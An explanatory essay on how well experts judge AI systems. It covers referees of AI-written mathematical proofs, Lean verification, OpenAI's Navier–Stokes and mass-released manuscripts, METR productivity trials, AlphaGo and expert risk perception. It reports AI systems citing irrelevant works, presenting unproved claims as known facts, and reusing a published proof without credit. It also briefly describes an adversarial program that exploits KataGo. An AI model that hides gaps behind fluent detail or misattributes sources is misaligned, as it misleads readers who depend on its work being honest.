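The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked out the routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one. A UCLA solution spells out that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 covers easy material at length, then handles the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph appeals to standard arguments, which aren't sufficient, and cites several important works unrelated to the claim.

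On Problem 3, about weighted sums of random numbers, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers they cited. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would be a form of an unproved conjecture.

Readers usually take detail as a sign of care, so this pattern makes a bad proof look better than it is. It also makes spot checks unreliable, because someone who picked ten steps at random would probably get ten routine ones and find them all correct. OpenAI may have made the problem worse by instructing ChatGPT in its prompt not to return until it had a complete proof.

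Even specialists could not always tell whether a claim in a solution was true. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 presented a key claim as a known fact, with one citation that covers only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees knew that the claim wasn't in the literature. They thought it was probably true but couldn't confirm it, despite spending a lot of time looking for a proof, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

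Still, the referees mostly agreed, and they reviewed 39 solutions in a two-day meeting. A typical journal review takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. But the solutions were at most 12 pages long and in the referees' own specialties, and Williams still called the work painful and thankless.

### Borrowed proofs and new ones

A passing grade mainly meant that a solution was correct. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations or explanations were.

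Problem 2 shows how much that rule could hide. Several years earlier, Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. His problem was a variant of that theorem, and he wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. The three systems that solved it all followed his published proof. ProofCouncil's solution adapted the proof line by line in places, down to the letters he used as labels, and never cited him. Williams told Scientific American that one might call such omissions plagiarism if a human had made them.

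A reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper could have checked every step and concluded that an AI had invented the argument. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in print. Even a reader who follows the logic perfectly can't judge whether an argument is new without knowing what other people have written.

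Some of the work was new. The second half of the same ProofCouncil solution builds a band from six triangles in a way that surprised and impressed the referees. On Problem 3, ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that appears to be new, although it missed the connection to a well-known conjecture that the problem's authors considered their main idea.

Other solutions were correct but taught readers little. All three referees accepted ChatGPT's proof for Problem 6, but one observed that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out." A reader can check each line of such a proof without learning how to approach the next problem.

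First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately for the October 2026 batch. The organisers also gave wrong answers negative marks, so that a system would score higher by submitting nothing. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of ten problems correctly. Astra alone answered seven correctly, at a total cost of $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

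The other two scores were lower. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score, which First Proof cites as evidence that exposition remains weak. Each batch has only ten problems, which change each time, so the rise from June is only a rough measure of improvement. But the systems clearly got better at finding proofs, though they still don't explain them well. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027.

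### What Lean checks

Thirty specialists can't meet for two days every time an AI system writes a proof. Many mathematicians hope software can take over part of the checking, and the program they use most is Lean. A person or an AI system rewrites the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, which requires an explicit definition for everything. A small core program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic. If any step is missing or wrong, the proof doesn't compile.

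Lean is therefore well suited to catching the fault that the First Proof referees kept finding. Its kernel won't accept "by standard arguments" or a citation of a famous paper in place of a proof. The keyword "sorry" lets a programmer leave a gap for later, but anyone can search the code for that word.

The kernel checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one people care about. Suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but it would not settle Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

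A further problem is that the Lean version of a proof can be correct while the version written for people is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned code that compiled because it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

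### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach a singularity, a point where the equations predict that some quantity becomes infinite. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

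The theorem states that a smooth outside force, acting only in a limited region for a limited time, can make the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without bound within a finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact statement and notes that it does not cover the case without an outside force.

The official prize problem requires a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI's result covers the two that allow a force, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. On that reading it settles the prize problem, though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. A compiler could not have detected this difference, since the formal statement may be exactly what the official rules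 require.

Specialists soon came to believe the theorem. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code compiled and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. He also said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood, because it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 Fields medallists who had signed a statement criticising AI companies, said that extracting any human understanding from the paper had been very difficult.

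Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called OpenAI's paper terribly written. He is not neutral, since he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to solving the problem themselves, and he suspects that OpenAI knew of their approach. OpenAI denies using their work. But he was just as frank about his own paper, which he said he had rushed out in response, and Maynard and Gómez-Serrano judged OpenAI's paper much the same way. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

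A month later, Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found places where the code proves something different. In one estimate, the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function (its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on). The closest Lean theorem requires five, so the Lean result is weaker, and its proof adds up a different series. In another case, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

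They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify its argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper's argument. This matters most to people who want to learn from the result, because nobody has verified the argument they can read.

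As of 12 September, no independent verification had been refereed, and the Hindustan Times article describes mathematicians as still trying to follow the proof two months after its release. A few mathematicians have begun to use it. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) works out three properties of the flow in OpenAI's construction, but describes the singularity as something the manuscript asserts. Such work may eventually provide the understanding that Maynard found lacking.

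### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the problems fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

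OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

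People found errors in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, within four days, so the true rate is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. An error in one manuscript can also affect others that rely on it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release.

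The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The important zeros lie in a strip where one coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie exactly on the line at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the strip's edges that keep narrowing further up. The manuscript rules out zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

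This result is also among the easiest to trust. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so a mistake like the one with "prime" is unlikely. Someone has since replicated the check. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original ones across the release as a whole.

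Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the zeta result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof. The physicist Hal Tasaki had worked for almost 40 years on a problem that two of the manuscripts claim to solve. He said in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* that the release symbolized a historic turning point.

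Others had tried to read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

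These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because Kontorovich was judging how much a theorem matters and Bauerschmidt was judging how some papers read. The zeta manuscript could be correct and enormously important without containing a deep new idea. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Others have already done follow-up work on it.

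Checking the results in Lean can't confirm how OpenAI got them. The company says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can run the model themselves. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full or partial success on roughly one in 11. Sutherland thinks the company should also publish the list of failures. Without it, specialists can check the successes but can't tell what kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

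Later in October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Proving its existence is part of another $1 million problem. A committee of five physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page manuscript because they wanted to be convinced that it was correct, but released it in November after criticism. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The post also disputes OpenAI's description of one part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, because the construction contains no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. This objection would hold even if the entire formal proof compiled.

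## When specialists misjudge AI

The referees who found false citations in AI-written proofs were each judging one piece of work in their own specialty. Specialists have been much less reliable when judging how strong an AI system was, how much it was helping them, or how it would affect other professions.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They started with opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually came up with a single plan under pressure and didn't need another. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong. They write that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time.

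They settled on two conditions. The expert's environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both. They could detect that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers eventually helped them describe the signs, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The stock market doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

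In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches seemed correct.

Experts can't use their own confidence to tell whether they meet the conditions for reliable judgment. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but knowing this didn't make him any less sure about the next candidate.

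The same person can also have reliable intuition in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it.

### Formulas against clinicians

Researchers have tested expert prediction since the 1920s by comparing it with simple arithmetic. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe what they believe was the first such test, a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and crime, were in the prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists, who made their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who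 would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with a formula's in 1954 and found that the clinicians almost never beat the formula. By 1996 he and William Grove had 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula did. Their experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a fuller report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

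One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the scores. On new cases, the formula almost always did better than the clinician, because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

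These results don't make experts unnecessary. Burgess relied on expert opinion to decide which facts counted in a prisoner's favour, so experts may be worse at combining evidence than at knowing what to look for. The studies also covered predictions from a given set of data. Noticing that a chatbot has left out a drug interaction is a different task, and a formula can't do it unless somebody has thought to include that interaction.

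A formula helps only if people use it. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an experiment with 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and could revise their answers. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals were reluctant to take advice in general and gave little weight to either source. Among participants told that the advice came from an algorithm, the public's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

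The evidence that specialists were reluctant to take the advice is stronger than the evidence that this reluctance made them less accurate. Accuracy was measured on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. Under the researchers' scoring rule, someone who copied the advice on all three questions would have scored worse than someone who answered 50% each time.

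Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 researchers in their own field, recruited mainly through a mailing list for people who study judgment, to predict the results of another of their experiments. The researchers expected people to trust an algorithm less than a person on questions of romantic attraction, but people trusted it more. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students.

### Does judging AI meet the two conditions?

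A pharmacist's sense of which questions a chatbot gets wrong may be out of date after the developer releases a new model, even though her knowledge of drug interactions is still valid. In an earlier review of professional skill, James Shanteau listed livestock judges and soil judges among genuine experts, and one factor he considered was whether the thing being judged stays the same. AI systems can change several times a year, often without any visible change to the page where people type their questions.

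Specialists also get uneven feedback on AI output. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but may need months to learn whether it is hard to maintain. A pharmacist rarely hears what happened to people who followed a chatbot's advice at home. Frequent ChatGPT users had better feedback when they learned to recognize machine-written articles.

Experience with human colleagues can also mislead specialists. Someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind, so people reasonably infer the second ability from the first. AI systems often don't follow that pattern. In the June First Proof test, the problems that had taken mathematicians longest weren't always the ones the AI systems failed to solve.

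The conditions therefore support an expert's judgment of a particular answer much better than her judgment of the system that produced it, and they support a forecast of what the system will do next year even less.

### Go players and AlphaGo

Go professionals were unusually well placed to judge an AI system, because Go has fixed rules, every game has a winner, and the best players have practised since childhood.

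In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a formal match. Professionals who studied the games after their release in January 2016 generally thought the program was strong but not yet at the level of the champion Lee Sedol. Lee predicted he would win his own match against AlphaGo that March by 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

The professionals may well have been right about the October games. DeepMind kept training AlphaGo for the five months between the matches, so Lee faced a much stronger opponent than Fan had. A human professional would hardly improve in that time, and the forecast relied on the assumption that the program wouldn't improve much either.

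Go professionals also found it hard to judge individual moves. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players had learned to avoid this kind of move so early in a game because it lets the opponent build secure territory underneath. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called it very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. Fan Hui was puzzled at first, then came to think it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

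In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move of his own, the 78th. AlphaGo replied with several moves that looked bad to the commentators, and this time they were bad. Strong players' sense that a move was wrong had misled them in the second game but was correct in the fourth, and they could not tell from that sense alone whether to trust it.

After 2016, many Go professionals began studying with programs stronger than any human. One of the best, KataGo, had a serious weakness, which researchers found without a Go master's help. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding whatever worked. It won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond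 to the threat to the ring until it was too late.

The attacking program was a poor Go player that even amateurs could beat. That helps explain why masters had missed the flaw, since they had learned against opponents who would have punished such play. Once the researchers understood the trick, people could use it too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during the games.

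Masters first underrated Go programs, then learned to treat the programs' judgment as better than their own. It usually is, and a player who follows KataGo's advice will normally improve. But players could not learn about a rare position from thousands of ordinary games in which it almost never came up.

### Programmers who felt faster

Unlike the Go players, who were judging an opponent, programmers who use AI also have to judge how it affects their own work. METR compared programmers' impressions of this effect with measured times. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

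Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers were paid $150 an hour and finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

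| Who estimated | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The margin of error for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight. But the 20% time saving that programmers thought they had made is well outside that range.

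The programmers could tell a long job from a short one but misjudged the effect of AI, which is a good example of fractionated expertise. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, between the time the programmers expected a task to take and the time it took.

They also lacked the feedback that would have corrected them. Each programmer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that when programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. Work with less typing may have felt faster. Some programmers said that using AI took less effort, though Becker and colleagues considered the evidence on this unclear.

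The slowdown itself probably had several causes. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they took. They already knew their projects very well, and reported that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up

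METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

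METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because AI had become useful enough to distort the results. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

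This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the models he was using when he wrote would do the same. He thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

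The second trial leaves the finding about self-assessment mostly intact. Programmers in early 2025 believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. They later believed it was saving them even more, and they could be right without being any better informed. However, those who turned down paid work to keep using AI probably get something from it, even if that is comfort more than speed.

### Hinton and the radiologists

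AI specialists can understand a system thoroughly and still misjudge the work it is supposed to take over. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

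Nine years later, radiologists were in short supply. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. The clinic was also using hundreds of AI models in radiology.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings, than those who followed the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. But radiologists still made the decisions, and screening mammograms are unusually uniform, so a program that does well on them may not be able to read other kinds of images.

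His bigger mistake was to overlook the rest of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss findings with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Radiologists already knew all this in 2016 and could have told him.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a fair defence of his view of image analysis, but not of his advice. A medical student deciding whether to spend years training needs to know about the whole job, and the timing matters a great deal to her. If hospitals had followed the advice, the shortage would have been worse.

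### Epistemic trespassing

Hinton engaged in what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. In a 2019 article, Ballantyne defined it as passing judgment in a field where one lacks expertise, after earning expertise in another. Ballantyne's examples include Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skills needed to interpret it, or both, and success in their own field can make it harder for them to notice what they lack.

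Many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field, so Ballantyne doesn't conclude that everyone should keep to their own subject. Whether to stop training radiologists is one such question. A radiologist who had dismissed neural networks in 2016 without knowing how fast they were improving would have been trespassing as well. The best answer would probably have come from radiologists and AI researchers willing to question each other.

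People outside a field can sometimes judge an AI's ability in it better than specialists can. DeepMind's engineers could not have beaten a Go professional, but they had better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than the professionals did, because they could play each new version against older ones. An objective score can make up for a lot of missing expertise, but nobody had one for the work of a radiology department.

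### Ten problems that only looked open

OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems in October 2025 is a different kind of trespass, because the people involved knew a lot of mathematics. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern techniques would solve the easier ones and leave a core of problems that showed the limits of current knowledge. He had ChatGPT write the site's code.

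The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

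In Ballantyne's terms, OpenAI's researchers had the skills to follow a proof but lacked a piece of evidence. They didn't know what one man meant by one word on his website, though they could have asked him. The Decoder reports that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", so careless wording was also to blame.

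Some critics then erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. According to Bloom, the model had found references, and people had presented them as new solutions. Finding them was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of literature search a more immediate use of AI in mathematics than solving the hardest open problems.

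Within a year of the embarrassment of October 2025, AI systems were solving problems that really were open, and anyone who remembered only that episode would have been badly out of date. Bloom helped to write a test of 68 Erdős problems, which he chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), with a budget of $300 per problem. This score doesn't measure the share of all Erdős's problems that AI can solve, because the test excluded any that people or AI systems had already solved. Epoch AI, which published the test, counts 1,217 problems on the site.

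### Are people just using different models?

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that much of the disagreement over AI comes from people using different systems for different things. He said many people still based their opinion on a free version of ChatGPT they had tried the year before. He also said even the best models had improved much more at programming, mathematics and research than at everyday writing and advice.

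Karpathy gave two reasons for the uneven progress. Developers can train a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and it is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether an essay is good. Businesses also pay more for programming, so AI companies put more effort into it. People who paid for the strongest models and used them for technical work were therefore astonished, while others laughed at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode getting simple questions wrong. Karpathy thought both groups were accurately describing what they had seen.

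The voice mode shows how easily people can test the wrong system. Willison (2026) points out that it ran on a much older and weaker model than the ones people could type to, though most people would expect the voice version to be the smartest. When he wrote in April 2026, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff.

Many outdated opinions about AI, including some held by specialists, come from assuming that evidence which was sound when it was collected still applies. The Go professionals had studied an earlier version of AlphaGo than the one Lee played. Similarly, a programmer who dismissed AI in 2026 because of METR's first trial would have been relying on tests of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

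It can't explain errors that experts found in current systems. The First Proof referees found invented theorems and missing steps in work by some of the strongest systems available in June 2026, in one of the fields where Karpathy said progress had been fastest. In October, GPT-6 Astra was much better at proving statements than at citing its sources. Karpathy's point about training may help explain that pattern, since a computer can check a formal proof more easily than it can decide who deserves credit, but knowing why a model makes an error is no reason to doubt the specialist who found it.

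Different access to AI also cannot explain why people disagree about the same output. The trained writers and general readers in the imitation experiment judged the same passages and still chose differently when the AI had only been prompted. In METR's first trial, the machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies, who presumably knew the tools better than most of the economists. Yet the two groups' forecasts differed by one percentage point, and both were far too optimistic.

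Heavy use also doesn't guarantee good judgment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable AI made their work, because people may use it to speed through tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the question's wording. People who used AI more reported larger gains in value.

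METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. That knowledge might have made them more accurate or too cautious, and the survey doesn't show which. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Heavy users may well gain more than others, but their own estimates are weak evidence of how much.

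Some people who agree with Karpathy about what AI can do still object to it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into power users, doubters and "resisters". Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A better model would probably change a doubter's mind but might worry a resister more.

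## Judging risk: AI researchers, forecasters and the public

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is dangerous. In American surveys, the public is much more worried about AI than the people who build and study it. This may be partly because the two groups mean different things by risk.

### Chance times harm

Engineers and insurers often define a risk as the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a type of machine kills one person every year, and a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 1,000 people. By this definition the two carry the same risk, an average of one death a year, but many people would still rather live near the machine.

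In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The groups included 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students and 15 people who assessed risks professionally. The table shows how some of the hazards ranked, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League members | Students | Risk professionals |
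|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while the lay ratings followed it much more loosely. Lay people misjudged some of the death tolls, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, yet they estimated that it killed very few people in an ordinary year, fewer than any other hazard.

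Slovic's group then asked people about other qualities of each hazard, an approach known as the psychometric study of risk. These qualities fell into two clusters. Hazards high on the first, "dread", were hard to control, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and endangered some people for the benefit of others. Hazards high on the second were new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Lay ratings of risk rose steeply with dread, as did the wish for strict regulation, but the professionals' ratings were only weakly related to dread.

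Some of this is reasonable. People can object more to a danger imposed on them than to an equal one they chose, and figures for an ordinary year leave out the rare disaster that many of the League members and students had in mind. Other parts are harder to defend, since familiarity doesn't make a hazard less deadly.

The study is weaker evidence that the professionals were right. It included only 15 of them, among them a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and nobody could have been an expert in all 30 hazards. In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing expert and lay judgments of risk and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

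AI has many of the qualities that lay people dread. It is new, its workings are hard to observe, and most people have no say in how companies build it. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew Research Center's work on science and society, discussed the Center's surveys with the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The two fears that stood out were that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can control it.

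### Pew's paired surveys

The best-known comparison of specialists and the public is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI specialists between August and October.

| | AI specialists | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
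| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
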